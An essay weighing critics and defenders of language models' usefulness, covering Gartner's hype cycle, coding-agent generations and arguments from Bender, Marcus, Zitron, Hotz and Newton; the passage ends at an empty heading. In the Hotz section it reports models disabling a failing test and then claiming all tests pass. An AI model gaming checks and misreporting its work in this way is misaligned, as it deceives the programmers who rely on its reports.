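# The dispute over whether language models are useful: hype, dismissal and the evidence

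## What the dispute is about and how it developed

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or computer code in response to a request. Language models reached the general public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use through a web page. Programmers, researchers and mathematicians have disagreed ever since about how useful the models are. Enthusiasts say they are already changing technical work substantially, while sceptics say they do much less than their makers and admirers claim. The argument has been especially lively in programming, partly because programmers adopted the tools early and partly because their work leaves records that researchers can count.

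### Four claims that people run together

Critics who call AI "hype" can mean different things. Some mean that the tools do not work, because the code is wrong, the answers are invented, and checking them takes more time than the tools save. Others grant that the tools work but object that vendors promise far more than they deliver. Others think the tools work well enough to do damage, for instance by flooding a website or a software project with AI slop, low-quality material that takes little effort to produce but a lot of effort for others to check. Still others think investors have paid too much for the companies that build the tools, whatever the tools can do.

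People often confuse these claims when they argue, and cite evidence for one as if it supported the rest. Evidence that the technology is oversold is one example. In June the market-research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that more than 70% of the projects begun in 2026 to move companies off mainframes, the large central computers that still run much old business software, would fail to bring the intended benefits because the companies had overestimated what generative AI could do. (Generative AI, or GenAI, is the industry's term for language models and for programs that make images, sound and video.) Its analyst Alessandro Galimberti described "a widening gap between the marketing promise of GenAI" and its ability to handle complex legacy code. This is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on such projects, and it concerns one notoriously hard kind of job. A tool that fails at translating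 forty-year-old banking code can still be useful for building a new web page.

Evidence that language models cause harm can also count against the claim that they are useless. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cite a finding by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Readers who have to sort through the extra books have a real grievance, but the increase also shows that the models can produce text people are able to publish.

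Gartner (2026) estimated in October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if providers keep spending at their current pace. An asset is impaired when it is worth less than the value recorded in its owner's accounts. To cover the announced spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030. Whether they get it depends on prices, competition and interest rates as well as on what the models can do. Investors can lose money on a useful technology, as many did in the British railway boom of the 1840s.

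The inference also fails in the other direction. Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger on language models, argued in 2026 that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had found "product-market fit", meaning a product that customers want enough to pay for. He pointed to rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter, and to stories of companies surprised by the size of their staff's AI bills. Large bills are good evidence that people use the tools, but weaker evidence that employers get their money's worth, and they don't settle the question of the $8.5 trillion.

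A test of the tools alone can therefore settle only the claim that they do not work. Testing the other claims requires comparing the result with something else, such as a vendor's promise, harm to a third party or a share price.

### Earlier booms and the hype cycle

Sceptics can point to two earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. In the 1960s leading researchers, including Herbert Simon, expected that within about twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill rests on unspoken, bodily know-how that no set of explicit rules could capture. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises and that its methods broke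 down as problems grew. Britain then cut its support for AI research at most universities, American military funding tightened in the same years, and the slump became known as the first "AI winter". A second boom followed in the 1980s around expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter followed. This history doesn't wholly favour the sceptics, though. Dreyfus was right about the timetables, but he had also scorned chess programs, and he lost a game to one in 1967. Expert systems were oversold, but the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that one of them saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

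Gartner's standard model of such swings is the hype cycle, a five-phase curve of expectations over time that its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. The Innovation Trigger is a breakthrough or product launch that attracts attention, often before anyone has a usable product. Publicity then raises expectations beyond the evidence, to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. In the Trough of Disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns, and some suppliers fail. On the Slope of Enlightenment, the surviving suppliers improve their products and users learn where the technology fits. On the Plateau of Productivity, the technology goes mainstream.

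The vertical axis of Gartner's curve measures expectations, according to the explanatory notes in its *2026年中国数据、分析和人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2026), the edition for data, analytics and AI in China. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* reports that Gartner places a technology on the curve by looking at stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries. A technology's position therefore largely reflects confidence in it, and it can sink into the Trough even while it is improving.

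Generative AI moved through the early part of Gartner's hype cycle roughly as the theory predicts. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Gartner placed it at the Peak of Inflated Expectations; BigDATAwire's *GenAI Re-Debuts Atop Gartner’s 2023 Hype Cycle* (2023) recalled that many people had spoken of an "iPhone moment" for AI. The following June, Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed it past the Peak and said that in most cases it had yet to deliver the business value buyers anticipated. By August 2025 it was in the Trough of Disillusionment. BigDATAwire (2025) partly blamed the buyers, since only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI.

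Gartner's 2026 assessments put different uses of generative AI at different stages of the hype cycle. Chi-gyu Hwang of the Korean outlet Digital Today, relaying a May article in The Register, wrote that Gartner had assessed 30 generative AI technologies and found none on the Plateau, while applications such as coding assistants were climbing the Slope. In July Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) ranked language models as the most mature technology on the chart and expected assistants and applications to reach the Plateau soon. It also forecast that at least half of generative AI projects through 2028 would overrun their budgets. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put "agentic AI", meaning systems that decide and act over many steps towards a goal, at the Peak. It reported that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so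 within two years. In October Gartner (2026) reported that concern about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves, and predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic projects by the end of 2027. A coding agent, a language model set up to edit files, run programs and correct its own work, seems to count both as a coding assistant, which Gartner places on the Slope, and as agentic AI, which it places at the Peak.

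A more basic problem is that few technologies follow the curve at all. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's charts. According to *Worth Reading* (2020), he concluded that many technologies died, others progressed unnoticed, and observers missed major technologies even as these became mainstream. His firm, Icon Ventures, summed up how well Gartner's predictions had done as "Not that well." In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth of them go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. It found that six in ten of those that fall into the Trough never recover, so entering the Trough doesn't reliably predict either success or failure. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida went further in *Mirage of maturity* (2026), arguing that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover, whatever the state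 of the underlying technology.

Even the cycle's timescale is so loose that almost any history can be made to fit it. Gartner's notes give three to five years as the usual time to pass through the cycle, but Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the subject with Fenn, told The Irish Times that it can take 10 to 30.

### Three generations of coding tools

The hype cycle also tracks opinion about a technology under one name, as though the technology stayed much the same. Coding tools have changed a good deal since 2022, and an opinion about one kind can be a useless guide to the next.

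Autocomplete came first. The program reads the code around the cursor and suggests the next lines or a whole function, and the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or ignores it. The first widely used tool of this kind was Copilot, from GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is stored and shared. GitHub opened a preview in June 2021 and put Copilot on general sale in June 2022. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts the preview as the launch, while Demirer and colleagues use the later date.

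Programmers using interactive assistants describe a task in words. At first they did this in a chat window and copied the code into the project by hand. Since early 2025 they have more often used a supervised agent, which searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, while the programmer watches and approves the changes.

An autonomous agent carries out a whole task that a programmer assigns in writing. GitHub's version starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds and changes the relevant code, runs tests and sends back a draft pull request, a proposed change that others review before the project accepts it. The boundary is blurred in practice, since tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

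Demirer and colleagues compared the effects of successive generations of AI coding tools, using public activity records for more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool and when. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of related changes, by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the cumulative gain to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The tools were not randomly assigned, and people may adopt one just as a busy stretch begins. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Still, earlier field experiments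 had put the gain from autocomplete at roughly 26%, so the absolute figures may be too high. The growth from one generation to the next is harder to dismiss. However, commits measure activity, and not all of it necessarily ends in finished software.

Most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which Demirer and colleagues put at 15–50%, come from autocomplete and chat. The dismissive verdicts are also dated. In 2023 hobbyists and start-ups released early agents, such as AutoGPT, BabyAGI and GPT-Engineer, that could write files and repeat their attempts, but the underlying models could not sustain the work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reports that the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from open-source projects. People who tried an agent in the summer of 2023 and concluded that agents did not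 work were right about the agents available then.

Newer tools were not always better for users. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, tools from early 2025 that could already act as agents slowed experienced developers by 19%.

### From ChatGPT to late 2026

The main dates are these; those up to May 2025 follow *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* and Demirer and colleagues.

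- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Programmers soon use it to explain unfamiliar code and to track down errors.
- **February and March 2023.** Microsoft, Anthropic and Google follow with Bing Chat, Claude and Bard.
- **September 2023.** Copilot and its competitor Cursor build chat into the programmer's editor, which removes much of the copying and pasting.
- **Early 2025.** Supervised coding agents come into use.
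- **19 May 2025.** GitHub introduces its autonomous agent.
- **November and December 2025.** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2.
- **October and November 2026.** AI models prove several long-open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Many programmers say they changed their minds about language models after the releases of late 2025. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers and their managers, wrote in January 2026 that before those releases the tools had impressed many coders, but the general mood had moved steadily towards disillusionment. On 4 January Willison (2026) wrote that the new models were only incrementally better, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", suddenly putting many harder coding problems within reach. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, called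 the releases "the tipping point". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had publicly doubted coding agents that autumn, changed his mind. *November Inflection* (2026), on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades and has directed agents since.

The programmers' accounts do not quite agree on what happened. In January Willison credited GPT-5.2 and placed it in November, although OpenAI released it in December; the page where he collects his posts about the episode names GPT-5.1. The mistake hardly affects the broad dating, but these accounts are testimony from people who follow the tools closely and write about them in public. *November Inflection* points out that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models.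 Some of the apparent jump in ability must therefore have come from more people trying them. Measured evidence gives the programmers some support, since Demirer and colleagues found that the tools' effects on output followed the timing of major model launches.

The spread of use is much less in doubt. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents went within a year from promising tools in research papers to products in practical use. It found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by human developers alone, and that a large proportion of them added features or fixed bugs. By 1 December 2026, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) had attributed 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. That total mixes units, since it counts pull requests for Codex but automatic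 saves after every prompt for Replit Agent. It is a better guide to how widely people use agents than to how much useful work the agents do.

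## The case that language models are oversold

### The argument from mechanism

The best-known argument against language models is older than ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether the models had grown too big. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. Much of the paper is about problems such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in internet text, which is collected in quantities too large for anyone to inspect. The paper became famous after Gebru and another author, Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over it.

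"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best remembered for a short passage about what a language model does. Developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, so it learns which forms of words tend to follow which. The paper argues that nothing in this training connects the words to the things they are about. The resulting text "is not grounded in communicative intent", or in any picture of the world or of the reader's thoughts. The paper calls such a program a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that chance plays a part in the output. On this view, the output makes sense because readers supply the meaning, as people habitually do with fluent speech.

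Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea in 2020, in what the journalist Elizabeth Weil calls "the octopus paper". Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful answer.

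Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the argument for general readers in their book *The AI Con* (2025), and added that "AI" is itself a marketing term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, whose organisers needed one name for a varied set of research problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. These programs have little in common, but the shared name lets a company selling a chatbot get some of the credit for predicting protein shapes. Bender and Hanna advise asking exactly what someone proposes to automate, and why.

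This evidence gives good support to the claims that vendors oversell the tools and that the tools do damage, but much less to the claim that they don't work. Even the 2021 paper credited language models with advancing the state of the art on a wide range of tasks. Bender's recent public comments are also mostly about damage. In September Bender (2026) objected to the sales pitch that AI frees up time, because the pitch devalues the tasks people are supposed to hand over. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), broadcast in November as Anthropic's shares began trading, she asked regulators to look at present harms to the environment, workers, education and healthcare. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the data centres behind the boom aren't really necessary.

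Many people who repeat the phrase "stochastic parrot" mean that language models must fail. They reason that a program with no idea what its words refer to can be right only by luck or by copying. The best reply is that a model trained only to predict text can still learn about the world if doing so helps it predict. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They found that the model's internal activity contained a record of which pieces lay where. When they altered that record, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello is much simpler than the world that English describes, but the experiment shows that training on sequences of symbols alone can produce a working representation of what the symbols describe.

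Since 2021, developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to the training. A model tries to solve a mathematics problem or write a program, and software rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check. This favours answers that succeed, whether or not they resemble anything a person has written. A coding agent also runs its programs and reads the error messages, so its next step depends on more than patterns in its training text.

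*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem that had stood for 80 years. The AI proofs of October and November went further. Nobody had written these arguments down before, so the models were not just repeating existing text.

In *🎯🦜* (2026), the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio goes through the 2021 passage sentence by sentence to see which of its claims still hold. He allows that the training text is full of people sharing thoughts with one another, which the passage seems to deny, but says the model gets the form of their intentions without the intentions. He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because companies tune their models to suit an imagined reader. He says a chatbot that can look up live train data may be more useful, but that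 not much has changed at the level of meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text.

This may well be right about meaning. But if correct answers about trains don't count against the thesis, it is hard to see what performance could, and in that case the thesis can't be used to predict whether a passenger who relies on the chatbot will catch the train. The stronger version, that a model can only recombine what people have already written, can be tested, and the new proofs count against it.

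### Marcus on unreliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for more than two decades, argues that language models generalise from the examples they have seen and do not reliably learn the underlying rules. He expects them to make errors that are hard to predict whenever a problem differs enough from those examples. In his view, more training makes the errors less common but does not remove their cause.

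*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records, which researchers had announced could solve mathematical problems without a calculator. Marcus replied that a 70% success rate would be fine for basketball free throws but terrible for multiplication. A pocket calculator follows the rule and gets every product right, as would any system that had learned the rule. Marcus saw the same weakness in a 2025 study by Apple researchers, in which models broke down on harder versions of simple puzzles.

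Marcus's remedy is "neurosymbolic" AI, which joins a neural network to software that follows explicit rules. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) presented two mathematical systems from Google DeepMind as a sign of what should come after chatbots. Ordinary products have since adopted something similar. A coding agent that needs to multiply two large numbers can write and run a one-line program that gives the exact answer. Marcus can fairly say that the program supplies the rule, as he recommended, but the user gets the correct answer whether or not this vindicates him. His argument can thus be right about a language model on its own and still mislead people about the tools they can buy.

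Marcus publishes predictions and scores them himself. He made seven for 2024, including that no company would have much of a "moat" (a lasting advantage over its rivals), that there would be price wars, that nobody would find a robust fix for invented answers, and that profits would be modest. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3 model. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he gave himself 16 out of 17 for 2025. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, someone who posts as davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter and concluded that he was more right than wrong.

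I̶t is a respectable record, but not all of these predictions were equally risky.

A forecast that uses a word like "modest" can fit many outcomes, and Marcus's forecast that 2025 would end without artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine as capable as a person across the board) mainly required rejecting Elon Musk's prediction. Marcus's bolder forecasts have done worse. In July 2024 he wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", but more than two years later far more people use it. In December 2025 he forecast that people would see 2025 as the year the bubble peaked. OpenAI's valuation then rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in October, but he had also said that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the forecast difficult to score. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

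His forecasts about coding agents matter more for programmers. In 2025, Marcus wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that he seriously doubted agents could stop being error-prone within six months, and that December he judged that they had not become reliable. Many programmers changed their minds about agents in those same weeks. Marcus and the programmers can both be right, since a tool that still makes mistakes can become worth using once the mistakes are few enough or easy enough to fix.

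In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus returned in mid-2026 to his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2027. They include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. By his count AI could do at most two, though he counted before that autumn's proofs. The list is an effective answer to the chief executives he was responding to, who had announced that the "singularity", the point at which machines far outstrip people, was here. It is a poor guide to whether a tool helps with ordinary work, since the hardest tasks, such as the prize-worthy book, are beyond nearly all employees too.

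Marcus has better evidence of overselling in what he calls the Klarna effect, after the Swedish payments company. Employers boast that AI lets them cut staff, then quietly hire people again. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report that large employers were planning to add workers, with some executives blaming the costs and limitations of AI. Economic uncertainty had also held back hiring, so AI may not explain the whole reversal, but an executive withdrawing a promise about AI is a very direct sign of overselling. Marcus was less careful in November, when he wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused a large Microsoft outage, but gave no evidence that it had.

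Language models' unreliability is evidence that they are oversold and, for jobs in which nobody can check each answer, that they don't work. It would be evidence against Marcus's view if the models made as few errors as careful professionals, including on unfamiliar problems and reworded questions.

Since the summer, Marcus has put more weight on harm. He called for government regulation in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists phishing, disinformation, faked pornography and a wave of hacking that some have named "Black October". An unreliable tool can still be dangerous in the hands of criminals because they can tolerate many failures. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts may still be profitable. People who send invented bug reports to the volunteers behind curl, a widely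 used program for transferring data, also lose almost nothing by being wrong.

### The business argument

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast about the technology industry, is the most prolific critic of AI companies' finances. In *AI Had Better Work Out*, Zitron (2026) argues that "hundreds of billions of dollars are being invested to make single-digit billions", and that even those billions will come only if the data centres get built and their tenants can pay. He earns his living from subscribers who want to read such criticism, but he takes most of his figures from named press reports, which readers can check.

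According to Zitron (2026), in *Running Dry*, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its latest funding round and got $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $12.1 billion on providing its services and on research and development, against revenue of $5.7 billion. At that rate the new money would cover less than three months of spending, and Zitron suspects some degree of desperation.

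Zitron's own figures allow a less alarming reading. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and has since received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Zitron suggests that the company may have wanted to keep up with Anthropic before Anthropic's stock-market listing. He calls OpenAI's second-quarter revenue growth, to $6.7 billion, tepid. Revenue then grew quickly, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, The Next Web reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The company also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, which means it spent about twice what it took in.

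Zitron also worries about who else a crash would hurt. Nine companies tied to AI make up about 46.5% of the NASDAQ 100, an index of large American technology shares, and shares account for 37.9% of American household wealth, the highest proportion since at least 2000. He quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who said that if AI doesn't work out "we're going to have a problem". These numbers measure how much damage a crash would do, not how likely one is.

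Marcus reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that no laboratory can keep a lead because they all use similar techniques and data. Competition then pushes prices down while training gets more expensive, and he cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. By mid-November shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 29% in six months, those of Oracle 35% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. Marcus thinks this looks like a bubble popping. But he attributes the decline to upheaval in Nvidia's leadership and to the American midterm elections, and neither has much to do with what the models can do. The price war he describes also benefits anyone who uses the models.

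The business argument therefore supports the claim that investors have overpaid. It bears on usefulness only through prices, because if providers sell their services below cost, a tool that is worth buying today might not be worth buying at a price that covers its costs. The much-quoted report that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail concerns a separate question, which is what customers gain. Several profitable quarters at OpenAI or Anthropic, after paying for training and without help from suppliers or investors, would count against Zitron's argument. One such quarter won't persuade these critics. Marcus accepts that Anthropic has had a profitable quarter, but attributes it to subsidies from Musk and to "tokenmaxxing", the fashion for using as much AI as possible.

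In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) grants that language models can speed up "small units of work". He has used them to explain crash logs and, after half an hour of trial and error, to fix an add-on for his son's Minecraft game. He finds this a mediocre return on more than a trillion dollars of investment, and would never trust the tools with anything critical. His experiments provide little evidence of what a professional programmer can get out of an agent.

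### Hotz's six months with coding agents

George Hotz has much more experience. He became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, and later founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai and started tinygrad, an open-source library for building neural networks. According to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*, he had earlier praised OpenAI's o1-preview as the first model able to program at all. But in May 2026 he published *The Eternal Sloptember*, in which he predicts that adopting coding agents will be among the most costly mistakes in the history of software development.

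Hotz first wondered whether he was belittling the agents because he took pride in being a good programmer. So he spent six months trying to make them work, using them to write parts of tinygrad and to work out how a USB chip functioned. Each time he suspected that he could have done the job better and faster by hand. The agent made most of its progress at the start, and after that he felt as if he was pulling the lever of a slot machine, hoping to get the last details right. He still rates agents highly for quick prototypes, and AI as a replacement for most web searches.

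His central argument is that as an agent improves, the faulty code it still writes looks more and more like sound code, because the agent imitates the way programs usually look. Reviewers have always judged code partly by its appearance, since a person who writes tidy code with sensible names has usually thought about the problem, but they can't infer the same from an agent's tidy code.

This could be a serious problem even if agents make fewer mistakes than before. Suppose that one agent gets 20 changes in every hundred wrong and reviewers catch 16 of them, while its successor gets only ten wrong but reviewers catch five. The successor makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers miss five instead of four. Hotz didn't count missed mistakes, so he doesn't show whether this is happening. He also didn't time himself with and without an agent. To test his claim, someone would have to follow changes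 for months after they were accepted and record the faults found late. If those became rarer as agents improved, he would be wrong.

I find

 

Hotz's explanation of why agents fail is less convincing than his description of how. He thinks that models of this kind will never be able to program, and says he now sides with Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent critic. Yet he also says these models can clearly solve mathematical problems that he could never solve himself. If imitation were the obstacle to programming, it should limit them in mathematics too. A more likely explanation is that most software, unlike a proof, can't be checked completely. Hotz complains of models that disable a failing test and then report that all the tests pass. This is what one would expect if training rewards models for passing tests that capture only part of what the programmer wanted.

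He thinks large organisations will suffer most. The good programmers he knows have learned when to trust an agent, and outside a few confined areas they still read every line. A big company gets feedback more slowly, and its weakest programmers, who can't recognise bad code, may now produce ten times as much of it. The average quality of its code could then fall even if its best programmers improve. This is plausible, but he has observed it mainly from outside. His evidence on small teams comes from friends and coworkers, and his only evidence on Apple is that he has heard it is pushing AI on all its engineers. He suggests watching whether macOS, Apple's computer operating system, gets better or worse over the next two years, but too many other things affect its quality for the result to settle much. A fairer test would compare late-appearing faults in large and small organisations before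 and after they adopted agents.

Hotz's essay supports the claims that agents are oversold and that they do damage. It also supports the claim that they don't work, but only for finished, polished software. Other programmers have reported the same experience. One commenter in a forum discussion of *The Eternal Sloptember* wrote that getting production-quality code out of language models was "somewhere between uneconomical and futile", and was failing at the time to get Claude to optimise a program.

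Some of the heaviest users agree with Hotz about the code but disagree about what to do. Andrej Karpathy believes that a skilled user can become far more than ten times as productive, yet The Decoder quotes him as saying of the agents' output, "it works, but it's just really gross." An OpenAI developer who goes by "roon" expects AI-written bugs that are hard to find and bad enough to bring down whole systems, but still expects programmers to stop reading the code, because the bugs will get fixed eventually. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes agents doing things that would get a person fired on the spot, and says that his response is to start a thousand more of them. That makes sense if automatic tests can catch the bad work with little effort. Hotz's programmers read every line themselves, so a thousand agents would give them a thousand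 times as much to read.

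## The case against dismissing language models

Even prominent critics don't quite say that language models are useless. Hotz still searches the web with them, and Zitron used one to fix his son's Minecraft add-on. Many people online do say it, and other writers eventually lost patience with them. In December 2023, Willison (2023) posted an early complaint, friendly to the critics, which warned that calling AI useless "destroys all credibility" with anyone who has found the tools useful. Readers who catch a critic in one obvious error may ignore the critic's other claims, including those about harm.

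### Newton's two camps

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who writes the newsletter Platformer, attended a conference on AI in Berkeley in late 2024. He was struck by how little two groups of AI critics had in common. Critics outside the industry, who mostly wrote on social media and in newsletters, held that "AI is fake and sucks", while those who built or studied the systems held that it was "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second group in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer that December.

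By "real" Newton meant a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He also listed things people had done with AI in 2024. An Australian bank had halved its customers' losses from scams, a patient with the nerve disease ALS had regained a lost voice, and scholars had pieced together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. The number of users is decent evidence that people find chatbots worth opening, and the spending shows what investors believed. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objected that the list reveals very little about how the systems work, and he suspected that some were special-purpose programs with no chatbot in them. The objection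 is fair because Newton had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI and language models, and a program that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice is little evidence about ChatGPT.

Newton's more interesting argument is that sceptics focus on what AI does worst while engineers improve what it does best. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early models, got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them all right. Newton quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2022 had described a cycle in which a critic finds a trivial task that a new model fails and declares that it needs true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critic looks for another one. Marcus answered by email that developers had trained the newer models on his published examples, and that the models often "miss slight variations". In 2020 he and his colleague Ernest Davis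 had complained about whole classes of error, such as mistakes about causes and physical objects, and Marcus thought nobody had robustly fixed any of them.

Marcus is right that passing a published test proves little once the answers are in circulation. But a tool can become worth using while it still makes some kinds of error, as coding agents did. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus said he had never denied that models were improving, but had argued that the gains were shrinking. His example was Google's Gemini 2, which had scored 35.1 on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 34.3. Two more years of releases have weakened the suggestion that progress was running down. In his email, however, Marcus had also said that if generative AI did keep improving, the cause would probably be "other things beyond more data and compute". Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers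 fits that description fairly well.

Most of the replies to Newton complained that he had misdescribed the people he criticised. He had associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence may never arrive and that language models will soon fade away like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. Marcus replied that he expects AGI to come eventually and language models to survive as one tool among many. Newton had conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but argued that Marcus's work lends academic respectability to people who do.

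David Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, gave the most useful of these replies. *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* describes two ways in which a technology can go wrong. It may work as intended, but on such a scale that the results surprise everyone, or institutions may come to depend on it even though its flaws remain. His example is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Press coverage in 2012 raised privacy worries that assumed the system worked. In 2024 an audit found that it was wasting New York police officers' time. Karpf grants that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but its makers also want it used in medicine, law and defence. He thinks AI is dangerous because it does not work as advertised, a view that fits neither of Newton's two camps.

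Karpf also asked whose wrong predictions deserve some leeway. Sceptics had repeatedly underestimated the models, but enthusiasts had made bad forecasts too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would replace them within five years. Karpf gives less leeway to more powerful forecasters, since a billionaire's forecast can redirect public money even if it never comes true. That seems a sensible way to decide whom to watch closely, but it doesn't help much in deciding who is right about a given tool.

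In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, the technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) complains that Newton relies on stories about consumers and treats any attempt to understand OpenAI's finances with suspicion. This counts against Newton's claim about the industry's profitability, but not against the claim that 300 million users get something out of the product.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, sorts sceptics into eight groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), with Marcus in a category of his own, and asks whether each group believes that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answers no for seven of them, including cognitive scientists, teachers, and Bender and Gebru's circle. He answers "Kind of" for what he calls the neo-Luddite wing, where he puts Zitron. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only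 Zitron and the website Pivot to AI.

Riley's list of scholars and authors is persuasive about well-known critics, but it can't show how common the cruder view is among people who post anonymously or in passing. Karpf admits that anyone who combed through his posts would find him saying some version of "AI is fake and it sucks". Newton seems to have been right that the attitude exists, though wrong about the people he named. According to Karpf, Newton stood by the framing in a second essay.

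Newton's evidence of danger was also weaker than he suggested. He quoted Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. These figures don't separate attacks that used generative AI from those that didn't.

### Ptacek and his friends

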